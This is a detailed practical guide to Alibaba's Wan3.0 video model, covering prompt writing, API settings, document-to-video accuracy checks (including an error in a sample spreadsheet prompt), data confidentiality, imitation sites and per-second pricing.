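Each shot has a camera position and one main event. The overall description includes the characters' clothes because they have to stay the same across five cuts. Every sound has a visible source or a speaker.

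#### Alibaba's petrol-station prompt

Alibaba's longest comic sample is set at a desert petrol station, where a cowgirl fills her horse with fresh grass from a fuel pump. Its 30-second timeline has three 8-second blocks and a final 6-second block. In the first, the bored attendant sees her arrive. In the second, she walks to the pump and aims the nozzle at the horse's mouth. In the third, grass shoots out and the attendant stares. In the fourth, she pays and rides away, and a toothpick falls from the attendant's mouth.

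Atlas Cloud's analysis explains what each of the four parts before the timeline contributes. A short synopsis gives the joke. A colour scheme of teal sky and orange earth helps the shots match. The cast list describes the costumes and makes the attendant the character whose reactions the audience watches. The camera rule is to use calm, fixed shots and slow sideways movement, with a sudden extreme close-up when something absurd happens.

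The prompt also describes the lasting effects of each event. The attendant takes off his sunglasses in the second block and is still holding them in the last one, with dust on his face from the horse's tail. These details give the model a definite situation to continue from. They also let the user check the clip for continuity errors, such as the attendant wearing his sunglasses again at the end.

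The sample is a poor guide to pacing. It describes at least a dozen shots, which would average 2.5 seconds or less, about half of what Alibaba recommends. Runware's *Prompting Wan 3.0* suggests 5 to 8 seconds for each event and warns that the model will compress or drop content that doesn't fit the time. Atlas Cloud published the resulting clip and found that the close-up arrives at the right moment, but didn't report whether all the other shots appear. A user who borrows the structure would do better with half as many shots.

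#### Compared with a one-line prompt

The prompt "A cowgirl fills her horse with grass at a petrol station" contains the same joke but doesn't specify its timing. Wan3.0 could show the grass in the first second, or leave out the attendant, whose reaction is most of the comedy. It would also have only one event to fill 30 seconds, and Runware says the model pads the time in such cases.

Segmind, which resells the model, compares short and detailed prompts in its *Wan 3 Prompt Guide*. The tester first asked for "A chef making ramen" in a 5-second clip, with prompt rewriting off, and got competent but generic food footage that never showed the chef's face. The tester then described an elderly chef with glasses and an indigo apron, a cramped counter at night, two light sources, a camera movement and the sounds of the kitchen. With the same seed and settings, Wan3.0 produced the chef and setting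 described, and his face was visible throughout.

Segmind also tested time ranges in a 10-second clip with three shots. The cuts came at about 3 and 6 seconds, as specified in the prompt, and the apron and lighting stayed the same. These are single clips on one subject, and ten seconds is a much easier test than 30. Still, *From Synopsis to Storyboard*, a 2026 paper about video models in general, addresses the same problem. Its abstract attributes inconsistent and incoherent videos to the vague stories that amateurs supply, and the paper proposes using a language model to turn a synopsis into a detailed storyboard prompt.

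Alibaba offers something similar for Wan3.0, a downloadable add-on called "wan3-pe" that expands a prompt in an AI chat window. The user can read and correct the expanded prompt before paying for a clip.

#### Action and camera

Atlas Cloud advises writing emotions as visible movements. In one handbook sample, a graduate talks to someone for 30 seconds in a single close-up. To convey anxiety, the prompt describes a slightly furrowed brow and a gaze that moves from straight ahead down to her hands.

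Including numbers in a prompt can help with unusual movement. Another handbook prompt describes a fairy that flies like a dragonfly, crossing 60% to 90% of the picture's width in 3 to 5 frames, or a tenth to a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. The prompt also rules out slow floating in several phrasings, because video models tend to make movement smooth. In Atlas Cloud's stills from the clip, the fairy is sharp when hovering and blurred when dashing. Handbooks tend to show successful examples, so we can't tell from the stills how many attempts such a prompt needs.

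Alibaba Cloud recommends writing "Generate single shot" to get one continuous shot. Naming the camera movement also helps, since Wan3.0 sometimes adds unrequested cuts. Runware reports that the model responds well to ordinary terms such as "pan", "orbit" and "camera locked at eye level".

#### Dialogue and sound

Alibaba puts spoken lines in quotation marks in the prompt and says that Wan3.0 preserves the wording exactly. According to Atlas Cloud, the early-access handbook used curly braces. Runware recommends identifying a visible speaker and adding "no subtitles" to the prompt, or the words may appear on the screen. The user can also describe the speaker's emotion, speaking speed, tone and accent.

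If the prompt contains no lines or music, Wan3.0 may invent them. Alibaba's remedies are the sentences "No dialogue." and "No background music."

Dialogue takes longer to say than its length on the page suggests. Segmind gave the chef eight words in a 5-second clip and measured the soundtrack's loudness. He began to speak after about a second and finished after 3.25 seconds, which left time for a nod. Alibaba's sample with the film director and the actor has 62 words of dialogue in its English version. At 2.5 words per second, the pace Alibaba specifies for a narrator in another sample, this dialogue would take about 25 of the 30 seconds, and the actor also has to perform five wordless reactions. The lines may be quicker to say in Chinese, but anyone writing in English can check the timing first by reading the dialogue aloud with a timer.

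### Setting the length and shape

The API reference gives these options and defaults:

| Setting | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|
| resolution | 480P, 720P, 1080P | 1080P |
| ratio | adaptive, 16:9, 4:3, 1:1, 3:4, 9:16 | adaptive |
| duration | 2 to 30 seconds, or −1 | 5 seconds |
| audio | on or off | on |
| prompt_extend | on or off | on |
| seed | 0 to 2,147,483,647 | none given |
| watermark | on or off | off |

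The default clip length is 5 seconds, which is easy to overlook. It applies even to a 30-second script if the developer doesn't set the duration.

"Adaptive" matches the clip's shape to the source material, so it suits first frames, edits and extensions. For text alone, choosing a specific shape is safer. Alibaba Cloud mentions 21:9 as an option for text-only requests, but its API reference and Runware's list of picture sizes both omit it. In Runware's list, a square "1080p" clip measures 1440 × 1440 pixels, the same total as 1920 × 1080.

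#### Smart duration

A duration of −1 turns on smart duration, which lets the model choose the clip's length from the prompt and source material. Alibaba recommends it for edits, where it keeps the original length. It is also useful for a first draft when the user doesn't know how long the scene should be. Picsart suggests using the chosen length to check the script, since a 12-second clip for a 30-second idea probably means the prompt contains too little action.

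A prompt with time ranges already implies a clip length, so the user should set the duration to match. Runware turns on smart duration unless the user chooses a length. Alibaba's default is different, so the same prompt can return clips of different lengths from the two companies.

#### Prompt rewriting

Alibaba says that prompt rewriting, the "prompt_extend" setting, clearly improves results from short prompts but takes extra time. The added details may not match what the user had in mind. In Segmind's test, rewriting "A chef making ramen" added a steel kitchen, black gloves and a face mask. The clip was more detailed, but the chef's face was still missing.

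Segmind recommends leaving prompt rewriting on for prompts of under about 20 words and turning it off for carefully written ones of over 60. The advice for long prompts is reasonable but untested, because Segmind ran all of them with rewriting off. Alibaba's sample code leaves it on for a long prompt. The stronger reason to turn it off is that it may reword a character's description each time, which matters when several clips have to match.

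Alibaba's reply includes only the user's original prompt. fal's reply has an optional "actual_prompt" field, which, judging by its name, should contain the rewritten version. When that field is present, the user can check whether a strange detail came from the rewriting.

#### The seed

The seed is the number that determines the random noise a clip starts from. Using the same seed with the same prompt, source material and settings should reproduce the clip. Prompt rewriting makes this less reliable because the text that reaches the video model can change between requests.

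Reusing a seed doesn't preserve a character or a place when the prompt changes. Segmind used the same seed for all its ramen clips and got different chefs and kitchens. Reference images are the way to keep a character or place consistent across clips.

A seed probably won't reproduce a clip at a different resolution or length either, because a larger or longer clip needs a larger array of noise. Users can test the story and timing with a 480p draft, but the 1080p version is likely to differ in its details. Alibaba's reply doesn't include the seed, so users who may want to repeat a clip can choose their own seed and write it down.

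### Sending the request and fetching the clip

In the API, a request for the post-office clip would look like this, with the full prompt in place of the dots:

```json
{
  "model": "wan3.0-video",
  "input": {
    "prompt": "Overall: a quiet comedy in a village post office ..."
  },
  "parameters": {
    "resolution": "480P",
    "ratio": "16:9",
    "duration": 30,
    "seed": 4107,
    "prompt_extend": false
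  }
}
```

Source files go in a list called "media" alongside the prompt, with a label and an address for each. The prompt can have up to 20,000 characters. Alibaba cuts off anything beyond that without returning an error, so a very long script could lose its ending. The API key and the server address must belong to the same region, so a Singapore key doesn't work with a Beijing address.

The program checks the job's status, which starts as PENDING while the job is in the queue, then changes to RUNNING and finally to SUCCEEDED or FAILED. A successful job returns a link to the video, and a failed one returns an error message. Alibaba's Python library can send the request and wait for the result in a single call.

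Sending the request again during a long wait creates a second job, so the program should keep checking the first job's status instead. The task number and the finished file both expire after 24 hours, and status checks after that return UNKNOWN.

### Correcting the result

Many faults have a recognisable cause in the prompt or settings. The table combines Alibaba's rules with remedies from Picsart, Runware and Atlas Cloud. These three companies offer most of their remedies without before-and-after tests.

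| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A face, coat or product changes during the clip | Vague description, or no reference image | Supply an image and name the features that must stay the same |
| An action or line is missing | Too many events for the length | Cut events, or allow 4 to 6 seconds per shot |
| Little happens for long stretches | Too few events | Shorten the clip or add an event |
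| A new scene instead of an edited one | No editing phrase in the prompt | Begin with "Edit the video" |
| An extension at the wrong end | Confusion over "forward" and "backward" | Say "before the first frame" or "after the last frame" |
| Garbled words on a sign or screen | A description of the text instead of the text itself | Type the exact words |
| A 5-second clip from a 30-second script | The default duration | Set the duration to 30 |
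| Status UNKNOWN, or a dead link | More than 24 hours have passed | Generate the clip again |

Advice differs on how often to repeat a character's description. Segmind includes it once, in the overall description, which was enough to keep the apron consistent in the 10-second test. Atlas Cloud recommends using the character's name in every timed part and restating two or three fixed features where a change is likely, such as when the light changes. For a 30-second clip, the extra sentences are worth adding as a precaution.

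Drawn storyboards can also cause trouble. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Still Struggles With Storyboards?* warns that pages with many panels, or detailed character sheets, often lead to vague results because the model has to infer the order of shots and the characters' identities. It recommends turning each panel into a separate request for one shot, with its own references, action and camera instructions. The user then has to join the shots in a video editor instead of getting a finished 30-second file, but one bad shot no longer spoils the others.

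When only one detail is wrong, editing the clip is usually better than generating a new one, which could lose everything that worked. For a fault in the middle of a long clip, the user can cut out a few seconds around it, edit those and put them back. If the whole performance is weak but the script is sound, it makes sense to keep the prompt and change the seed. Runware can return up to four versions from one request, each with a different seed.

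If the prompt needs work, changing one part at a time shows what made the difference. It also helps to save the exact prompt, source files, settings and seed with every clip. If the file is lost after 24 hours, these are the only way to reproduce it, and they will work only if Alibaba hasn't changed the model since.

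## Turning slides, spreadsheets and webpages into video

Wan3.0 can make a clip from the content of a file or webpage, a feature known as document-to-video. For example, a user can submit a sales deck and ask for an advertisement without explaining what the product does. The clip may look convincing but contain a wrong figure, so it needs more checking than a clip of an invented scene.

### Accepted files and links

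A request can include one file or one link to a public webpage, but not both. According to its API reference, Alibaba Cloud limits files to 100 MB and 50 pages. It checks the page count of PDFs, text documents and presentations, but not of spreadsheets, plain-text files or Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks). It can therefore accept a workbook with twenty sheets, though the model may not use them all.

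Alibaba's Chinese API reference and its English guide give different lists of formats:

| Format | Chinese API reference | English guide |
|---|---|---|
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint (old and new versions) | Listed | Listed |
| PDF, plain text, Markdown | Listed | Listed |
| Apple's Keynote, Pages and Numbers | Listed | Not listed |

Alibaba doesn't explain the difference, so its API may not accept the Apple formats. The resellers EvoLink and Runware, in *Document and web inputs with Wan 3.0*, both include them. To be safe, Mac users can export Keynote and Pages files as PDFs and Numbers files as Excel workbooks.

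Users can combine a document with reference material. For example, a deck can supply the facts about a product, photographs can show what it looks like, and a recording can provide the narrator's voice. The API requires either a prompt or source material, so a developer could send a deck alone, with no prompt to direct the video.

Webpages must open without a login. According to Runware, the model reads the page as it stands at the time of the request, so the same link may produce a clip with different facts a month later. Saving the page as a PDF on the same day gives whoever checks the clip the right version to compare it with. (Using somebody else's page also raises copyright questions.)

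### How Wan3.0 reads a document

Alibaba has not explained how Wan3.0 turns a document into a video. One clue is a "thinking mode" in the API documentation of Scenario, a company that resells the model. In this mode, the model reasons about the request before generating the clip. The mode is optional for ordinary prompts but required for documents and links, and Scenario switches it on automatically for them. Alibaba's own API reference has no such setting, so its servers presumably run this step automatically.

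The tool that Alibaba's language models use to extract content from webpages also requires thinking mode, according to Alibaba Cloud's documentation index. Most likely, then, a language model reads the document, selects the content and writes a script, which the video model turns into pictures and sound. That would make document-to-video a more ambitious form of prompt rewriting. The language model could then misread or misstate a fact, and the video model could garble a fact that was correct in the script.

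It is unclear whether pictures in the document reach the video model. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Document to Video* describes a test by AI-Driven Lab with an eight-page deck for a pair of glasses. The clip correctly showed three specifications (45 g, 12 hours and 55 degrees) and the closing slogan, but the frame of the glasses changed from thick to rimless and then to a third shape. The video model may have received only a written description of the product, or it may have received a picture and failed to keep the glasses consistent across shots. Supplying product photos separately as reference images is worthwhile in either case.

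Wan3.0 makes a new film from the document as a whole rather than turning each slide into a shot. Runware reports that headings, lists and numbered steps help the model organise the film. It also advises naming three or four things to show, because a request to summarise the page gives less consistent results.

Runware's examples are weak evidence that the model can find facts by itself. One turns a beef taco recipe into a 15-second cooking video, and Runware says Wan3.0 took the seasonings and their order from the file. But the prompt already lists all six seasonings and describes every step. In another example, the prompt describes tonic fizzing over raspberry pulp in a glass of raspberry gin and tonic, although the recipe includes straining the drink first. Runware doesn't mention the conflict or say whether the clip followed the prompt or the recipe.

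### Alibaba's slide deck and encyclopedia page

In its guide, Alibaba Cloud gives three examples of document-to-video. They differ greatly in how much the user leaves to the model.

The first example turns a PowerPoint deck into an advertisement for smart glasses. The prompt describes the style and events in detail. The glasses emerge from darkness, the camera passes over the hinges and nose pads, the glasses rotate, and a young model wears them around a city. The video is also supposed to include "core parameter information", a brand logo and a slogan, none of which are in the prompt. Wan3.0 has to find these in the deck, so the example tests whether it can extract facts as well as generate video.

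Alibaba's sample code sets this advertisement to 10 seconds at 480p, which suits only a cheap trial. The prompt describes at least six shots, but only about two fit in 10 seconds at Alibaba's recommended 4 to 6 seconds per shot. Specifications in small text would also be hard to read at 480p. A user who wanted the whole sequence would do better with 30 seconds at 1080p.

In the encyclopedia example, the user supplies the article on Wang Wei, an eighth-century Tang dynasty poet and official, from the Chinese site Baidu Baike. The prompt is a single sentence asking for an animated video called "Who is Wang Wei" for first-grade children. Wan3.0 has to select what six-year-olds need to know about him and put it in words they understand.

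Atlas Cloud examined a 25-second clip of this example from Alibaba's early-access handbook. The drawing style stayed the same, but the poet's black cap had turned pale blue by the 22nd second. Atlas Cloud didn't compare the narration with the article, which would be the most informative test of the three because the prompt contains no biographical facts for the model to copy. The comparison would need to cover false statements and simplifications that would mislead children.

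### The sales spreadsheet

In the third example, Wan3.0 turns an Excel file into a 22-second video report on international online sales in the first half of 2026. The figures are gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold. The prompt divides the video into an opening with overall growth, a line chart of three markets, a bar chart for North America and a ring chart of each market's share.

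#### What the prompt gives away

The prompt specifies 25 cell values, six growth rates and the full narration, so this example does not show that Wan3.0 can find the important facts in a spreadsheet. A user could probably get much the same video by sending the prompt without the file.

The table below reconstructs most of the spreadsheet from the values in the prompt. The prompt gives every value in the table except the totals for February to May, which can be calculated by addition.

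| Market | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | 580 | 640 | 750 | 880 | 1,050 | 1,280 | 5,180 |
| North America | 420 | 480 | 560 | 680 | 860 | 1,260 | 4,260 |
| Europe | 580 | 610 | 680 | 750 | 830 | 920 | 4,370 |
| Total | 1,580 | 1,730 | 1,990 | 2,310 | 2,740 | 3,460 | 13,810 |

#### Checking the arithmetic

The rows and columns add up, and the North American growth rates are correct. Sales there rose 14.3% from January to February, from 420 to 480 (480 / 420 = 1.143). The later monthly increases are 16.7%, 21.4%, 26.5% and 46.5%, as in the prompt. June's 1,260 is three times January's 420, which is the 200% rise the narrator announces. The narrator is also right that no market had a dip, since all 15 monthly changes are increases.

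The overall growth rate is wrong. The opening shows the rise in monthly sales from 1,580 to 3,460, with a coral tag below it reading +45.7%. The prompt describes this figure as "H1 overall growth". The actual growth from January to June is:

(3,460 − 1,580) / 1,580 = 1.190, or 119.0%

Someone most likely divided the figures the wrong way round. Dividing January's sales by June's gives 1,580 / 3,460 = 0.457, which matches the 45.7% on the tag. The percentage could instead compare the whole half-year with an earlier one, since it comes from the same column as the half-year totals. It might then be correct, but it would need a different label and shouldn't appear under an arrow from January to June.

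The units are also inconsistent. The screen shows $1,580 for January while the narrator gives 15.8 million dollars. At the end, the total appears as $138.1M, although the cell contains 13,810. All of this makes sense if the spreadsheet counts in units of $10,000:

1,580 × $10,000 = $15.8 million

13,810 × $10,000 = $138.1 million

Chinese business tables often use 万, the character for ten thousand, as their unit. Whoever wrote the prompt converted the narration and the final total into millions but put a dollar sign in front of the raw values elsewhere. Someone watching without sound would think the company sold $1,580 worth of goods in January and $138.1 million in the half-year.

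The prompt also asks for all three lines to start "from the same Jan position". This is correct if it means the left edge of the chart, but wrong if it means the same value, because North America started at 420 and the other two markets at 580. A video model might draw all three lines from the same point.

All these mistakes were in the instructions, so Wan3.0 could reproduce its source perfectly and still mislead the viewer. Atlas Cloud repeated one of them when it built its own version of the film with other models and a made-up spreadsheet, again putting +45.7% under a rise from $1,580 to $3,460. It advises comparing every figure on the screen with the source, but that would not have caught this error because the source contained it too.

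#### What appeared in the finished film

Atlas Cloud also examined 12 frames from Alibaba's spreadsheet film. This is the most detailed published check of the feature's accuracy, though it covers one clip and comes from a company that sells access to competing models. The opening was clean, with the two sales figures and the growth tag spelled as the prompt specified. The charts had many faults:

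- The legend combined two markets into "Southeasta North America" and then listed North America again.
- The vertical axis had marks at 30, 60 and 70, with equal gaps between them.
- Labels on one line jumped from $335 to almost $4,000.
- The bar chart had four bars for six months, next to five growth rates.
- The ring chart's total read "$89,7M", with a comma for the decimal point.

Atlas Cloud's own findings don't support its conclusion that Wan3.0 preserves values and fails only at drawing charts. The prompt in Alibaba's guide specifies $138.1M for the ring chart, not $89.7M. None of the four labels Atlas Cloud read on the bars ($1,750, $1,580, $2,350 and $2,580) is a North American figure from the prompt.

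Alibaba may have made the film with an earlier version of the prompt or spreadsheet, which could explain the different total and the missing bars. An earlier version would not easily explain the line chart, where one of the last labels is $3,880, more than the June total of $3,460 given in the opening for all three markets. The same line also falls from $3,970 to $3,880, which contradicts the narrator's claim about dips. Until someone repeats the test with a known prompt and spreadsheet, it is safest to treat every number in a generated chart as unverified.

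#### Why small text fails first

The size of the text may explain why the opening succeeded and the charts didn't. In Wan2.1, each token covered a square of 16 × 16 pixels. A headline number 150 pixels high spans about nine of these squares, so the model has many tokens to represent each digit. An axis label 24 pixels high spans one or two. At 480p, the same label is about 11 pixels high, less than one square. If Wan3.0 works similarly, clips containing text need large characters and the highest resolution.

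Wan3.0 can also add text that the user didn't ask for. In Scenario's *Wan 3.0: The Essentials* (2026), the tester used "film noir" in a prompt to describe the style, and Wan3.0 rendered the words as a distorted neon sign. Scenario had not yet tried documents or links. Runware's document and webpage prompts all include "no on-screen text", which prevents this problem but also rules out clips that explain figures on the screen.

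### How much a 30-second clip leaves out

The spreadsheet prompt sets the narrator's pace at about 2.5 words per second. At that speed, a clip of the maximum length holds:

30 seconds × 2.5 words per second = 75 words

A 50-page report with 300 words per page has 15,000 words, so 75 words of narration is equivalent to 0.5% of it. A deck of 50 slides with 40 words each has 2,000 words, and the same narration is equivalent to just under 4% of that. Atlas Cloud makes the same point by dividing 30 seconds among 50 pages, which gives 0.6 seconds per page.

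Even Alibaba's spreadsheet film has too much narration. At the specified pace, the 59-word English script takes 23.6 seconds, but the prompt sets a length of 22 seconds, including a second of silence at the end. Numbers add more time, because "15.8" counts as one word but is spoken as three. The clip that Atlas Cloud measured lasted 23.04 seconds, so either the narrator spoke faster than specified or some of the script is missing.

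Putting more information on the screen helps only a little. The line chart is supposed to show 18 values in five and a half seconds, about a quarter of the film. Viewers would have to take in more than three values per second, along with the legend, the axes and the narration, and few would remember any of the values.

A short film can also mislead by omission. The narrator fairly calls North America the company's growth engine, since the region accounted for 840 of the 1,880 increase in monthly sales, or 45%. But the film never mentions that North America was also the smallest of the three markets over the half-year, $1.1 million behind Europe. The ring chart could show this, but the prompt forbids labels on the chart, and the two markets differ by only about three degrees of the circle. Many viewers would probably conclude that North America was the largest market.

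The user should therefore choose the message before generating the clip. A good brief for 30 seconds states one conclusion and perhaps two supporting facts, and gives the page or cell where each fact appears. Removing irrelevant pages from the document also narrows what the model can include. A report with six important findings needs six clips or a different kind of video.

### Checking a clip against its source

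This procedure covers the errors described above. Someone who didn't write the prompt should preferably do the checking, because people tend to see the figures they expect.

1. **Check the source.** Recalculate totals and growth rates before generating anything. This would have caught the 45.7%.
2. **List the facts.** Write down every number, name and claim that should appear, with its unit and its page or cell. The list is also useful for writing the prompt, since figures typed out in quotation marks leave less for the model to work out.
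3. **Read the numbers.** Pause wherever text appears and compare it with the list, including commas, decimal points and minus signs. Check each number when it first settles and again just before it disappears, since generated characters can change between frames.
4. **Match the labels.** Each market or product should appear once in the legend and keep its colour in every chart. Count the bars as well as reading them.
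5. **Convert the units.** Put the figures from the screen and the narration into the same unit. In Alibaba's example, $1,580 and 15.8 million dollars differ by a factor of 10,000.
6. **Measure the charts.** On a paused frame, North America's June bar should be three times as high as its January bar, measured from zero. Equal distances on an axis should stand for equal amounts.
7. **Transcribe the narration.** Compare the transcript with the document sentence by sentence. Words such as "every", "first" and "only" deserve particular attention, because they can make a claim stronger than the source does.
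8. **Look for omissions.** Show the clip to someone who hasn't read the document and ask what they concluded. If the document would change their mind, the clip needs another fact or a narrower claim.

Users can correct a wrong figure by cutting out the few seconds that contain it and sending them back for editing, so Atlas Cloud is too pessimistic when it warns that changing a single figure means generating the whole video again. Users need to check those seconds again afterwards, because the edit may also change other text in them.

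Adding numbers in a video editor is more reliable than having Wan3.0 generate them. The user can ask Wan3.0 for footage with no writing and an empty area on one side, then place the numbers there. The text will be sharp and easy to correct if the spreadsheet changes.

### Tools that use templates or code

Wan3.0 generates every frame, whereas older document-to-video tools assemble existing pieces. Atlas Cloud compares three of these tools. Kapwing places the document's text on a timeline, Pictory combines a script with stock footage, and Powtoon uses template animation and artificial presenters. Their videos can be much longer than 30 seconds. They can look generic, but the software draws text from a font, so a correctly typed number stays correct.

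Google's NotebookLM, a research assistant that works from uploaded documents, is a better choice for explaining a long report. Its Video Overviews launched in July 2025 as narrated slides, with pictures, quotations and figures taken from those documents. They can run for several minutes, long enough to present an argument and its qualifications. A language model still selects the content and writes the narration, so these videos also need checking for false claims and omissions.

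The safest way to make financial or scientific charts is to draw them from the data with a spreadsheet program or a script. The software calculates each bar's height from the cell, so a value of 1,260 produces a bar three times as high as 420. When the data change, running the script again updates the chart, and nobody has to check 690 frames to make sure the legend is intact. Mistakes in the spreadsheet, such as the 45.7%, would still appear in the chart.

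| Task | Suitable tool | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-second advertisement from a product deck | Wan3.0 with product photos | It can invent new footage, and viewers need few facts |
| A short cartoon about an encyclopedia article | Wan3.0, after checking the narration | The style matters, and the text can be simple |
| Quarterly results for managers or investors | Charts from a spreadsheet or script | Heights and labels come from the data |
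| A presentation with every slide in order | A recording of the slide show | Nothing is left out or redrawn |
| An explanation of a long report | NotebookLM or a similar tool | It has minutes instead of seconds |

Users can also combine the methods. For example, Wan3.0 could make a five-second opening with a warehouse and a delivery van, followed by charts from a spreadsheet program. Users can also export a finished slide as a picture and use it as the clip's first frame. The text is then correct at the start, and they can ask in the prompt for it to stay still while something else moves. They have to do this in a separate request without the document, because Alibaba doesn't allow a file and a first frame together.

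Atlas Cloud tried a similar method with Wan2.7, starting from a generated picture of the headline figures and asking for no legends or axis labels. All the numbers remained readable, including three new ones above the bars. The clip ran 5 seconds instead of the 10 requested, which also made the test easier.

### Confidential documents

Alibaba's servers must be able to download a document before Wan3.0 can use it, so a file on a company's internal network or behind a login won't work. For files, Alibaba Cloud's API reference lists a public web address or a temporary one, while developers can send images directly in the request. Anyone with the link could read an unpublished financial report at a public address, so a temporary link that expires soon after the job is much safer.

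Some resellers don't require a link. Runware, for example, accepts documents as direct uploads or as encoded text inside the request. The file then passes through the reseller's systems as well as Alibaba's, so the customer has to check both companies' terms.

According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the region setting determines where Alibaba stores data, and the deployment scope determines where it may run the model. A German company that chooses Frankfurt therefore also needs to check the deployment scope to find out whether Alibaba may process its files outside Germany.

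The API reference gives a deletion time for the finished clip but not for the source document. It also does not specify whether Alibaba may train its models on customers' files or which employees can open them. These points depend on the customer's contract, and a company with sensitive material should get the answers in writing before uploading it. Deleting the original from its temporary address does not delete any copy Alibaba has already made.

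Terms can also differ between models and resellers. Cloudflare's *Wan 2.7 I2V* page labels that older image-to-video model "zero data retention", which normally means the provider doesn't keep the customer's material after processing it. The label doesn't guarantee the same treatment for documents sent to Wan3.0, even through Cloudflare.

Users can reduce the risk by sending Wan3.0 only the pages that the clip will use, with customer names and unreleased figures removed. Office files can also contain speaker notes, hidden sheets, comments and earlier edits, which the model might read and include in the narration. Exporting the selected pages as a PDF usually removes them, but users should check the PDF before sending it. If even the shortened version is too sensitive to share outside the company, users can describe the scene in a prompt without the confidential details and add the real figures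 afterwards on a company computer.

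## Getting access, and what a finished clip costs

A 30-second clip at 1080p costs $6.00 at Alibaba's list price in Singapore and 36 yuan in Beijing. The final bill depends on discounts, any video the user supplies, and which company sells access. Some companies leave out functions that Alibaba's own service has.

### Alibaba's services and the resellers

The Wan website and the Qwen app suit people who want a few clips and don't write software. The website sells memberships, which started at $5 a month in February 2026, according to ImagineArt's *Wan AI Pricing Guide*. That was six months before Wan3.0, so buyers will need to check how many Wan3.0 clips a plan covers now.

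The API has no subscription and charges by the second. On 27 November, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* listed Hong Kong as well as the five regions available in August. For Frankfurt, Tokyo, Virginia and Hong Kong, the only deployment scope is "Global". Judging by the name, Alibaba may run those jobs anywhere in the world, so choosing Frankfurt probably doesn't keep a company's documents in Germany.

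Resellers often offer only some of the model's features. Cloudflare's *Wan 3.0 Video* limits clips to 15 seconds and prompts to 2,500 characters, and accepts no source material. OpenRouter's *Alibaba* page covers only the faster "prime" version, with text or a first frame as input. Vercel's *Wan v3.0 Video* allows 30 seconds and reference images, video and audio, but doesn't mention documents.

EvoLink's *Wan 3.0 API* accepts documents and webpages. It doesn't let customers cancel jobs, and it refers those who need video editing to Wan2.7. EvoLink says Wan3.0 has dropped prompt rewriting, but Alibaba's API still has that setting, so a function missing from a reseller's site may still exist in Wan3.0.

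### Imitation websites

Websites were selling "Wan 3.0" months before Alibaba released it. In April 2026, Tap4 AI's *Wan 3 AI Video Generator, Powered by Wan 3.0 Pro* advertised annual plans at about $17.90 a month. Alibaba's price list has no version called Pro. In May, the tool directory TopAIHubs described another site that charged $25 a month, although its own FAQ stated that nobody had confirmed an official release.

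TheJoAI's *Wan 3.0 AI Video Generator*, a directory entry with a launch date of 26 May, listed 4K resolution, 60 frames per second, 60-second clips and open weights. The real model is limited to 1080p, 30 frames per second and 30 seconds, and its weights are closed. The entry also quoted a technology chief who had supposedly used the product in production for three months. Flowith's March page called Wan3.0 open-source, and even gave it ratings and reported the results of a test prompt.

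A free "Wan 3.0" generator on an unknown site probably runs a different model, as Morphic's *Wan 3.0 AI video generator* warns. Offering downloadable weights is a clear sign of an imitation. A 4K option is weaker evidence, because a genuine reseller may upscale its clips. Before paying for a year, a buyer can ask which Alibaba model name the site uses and check for it in Alibaba's price list.

### Prices per second

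Alibaba's list prices in late November were still the same as at launch. The dollar figures below are Alibaba's Singapore prices as quoted by EvoLink, including those in its *Wan 3.0 Prime API*.

| Resolution | Standard, Beijing | Standard, Singapore | Prime, Beijing | Prime, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 0.30 yuan | $0.05 | 0.45 yuan | $0.068 |
| 720p | 0.60 yuan | $0.10 | 0.90 yuan | $0.14 |
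| 1080p | 1.20 yuan | $0.20 | 1.80 yuan | $0.28 |

Alibaba lists its prices in yuan. They are the same in Beijing, Tokyo, Frankfurt, Virginia and Hong Kong, but the standard version costs 25% more in Singapore. A developer who doesn't mind the "Global" scope can save a fifth of the Singapore price by choosing one of the other regions.

#### The 30% discount

Alibaba's launch discount on the standard version was due to run from 24 August to 23 September. 文少 reported that it lowered the Beijing prices to 0.21, 0.42 and 0.84 yuan. On 27 November, Alibaba Cloud was still advertising a "limited-time" 30% discount in every region, with no end date. With that discount, a second of 1080p video costs $0.14 in Singapore. The offer could end at any time, so a budget for next year should use the list price.

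Alibaba's discount makes some resellers' offers less attractive than they look. EvoLink advertises 25% off the official price, or $0.15 per second at 1080p, which is a cent more than Alibaba's reduced price. Atlas Cloud's *How to Choose Between Wan 3.0 Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3* listed a price of $0.16 at the end of August. AdGreetz charges $0.26, or 30% above list. Customers may still prefer a reseller because one account gives access to many companies' models.

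Alibaba lists no discount on prime, but in early December OpenRouter offered it at 30% off, from $0.0476 per second. Either OpenRouter was covering the cost itself or Alibaba had an unlisted promotion. Alibaba tells customers to look for current promotions in the Model Studio console, their account's control panel.

#### What Alibaba bills

Alibaba Cloud confirms the rule that EvoLink gives for source video:

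Price = (seconds of source video + seconds of output) × price per second

The output resolution sets the price for both parts, so a 480p source is billed at the 1080p rate if the user asks for a 1080p result. Images, recordings, documents and webpages don't add to the price, and turning off the sound doesn't lower it.

Alibaba doesn't charge for failed requests, but a request counts as failed only if it returns no clip, so a finished clip with a distorted face costs as much as a good one. No region has a free allowance.

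Long reference videos are expensive under this rule. A 5-second clip at 1080p based on 15 seconds of reference video counts as 20 seconds and costs 24 yuan in Beijing. For Wan2.7, Alibaba bills at most 5 seconds of reference video, and a 1080p second costs 1 yuan, so a similar request costs 10 yuan. Trimming a reference video to the two or three seconds that show the movement saves money.

Alibaba's default resolution is 1080p, so a developer who forgets to change it pays four times the 480p price for every test. EvoLink defaults to 720p for this reason. With smart duration, the user doesn't know the price in advance. A 1080p clip could cost anywhere from $0.40 for 2 seconds to $6.00 for 30. EvoLink sets aside enough credit for 30 seconds and refunds what the clip doesn't use, so a customer with a low balance may have to choose a fixed length.

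### Three budgets

All three examples use the standard version.

| Job | Billed seconds | Singapore, list | Singapore, 30% off | Beijing, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-second clip at 1080p | 30 | $6.00 | $4.20 | 36 yuan |
| Four 30-second drafts at 480p and one final clip at 1080p | 150 | $12.00 | $8.40 | 72 yuan |
| Edit of a 10-second video at 1080p | 20 | $4.00 | $2.80 | 24 yuan |

#### One clip

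The first budget covers only one attempt, and each further attempt adds $6.00. Choosing 720p halves the price, which may make sense for a video people will watch on their phones.

Six dollars is also the most a standard request can cost at these prices, because source video and output together can't exceed 30 seconds.

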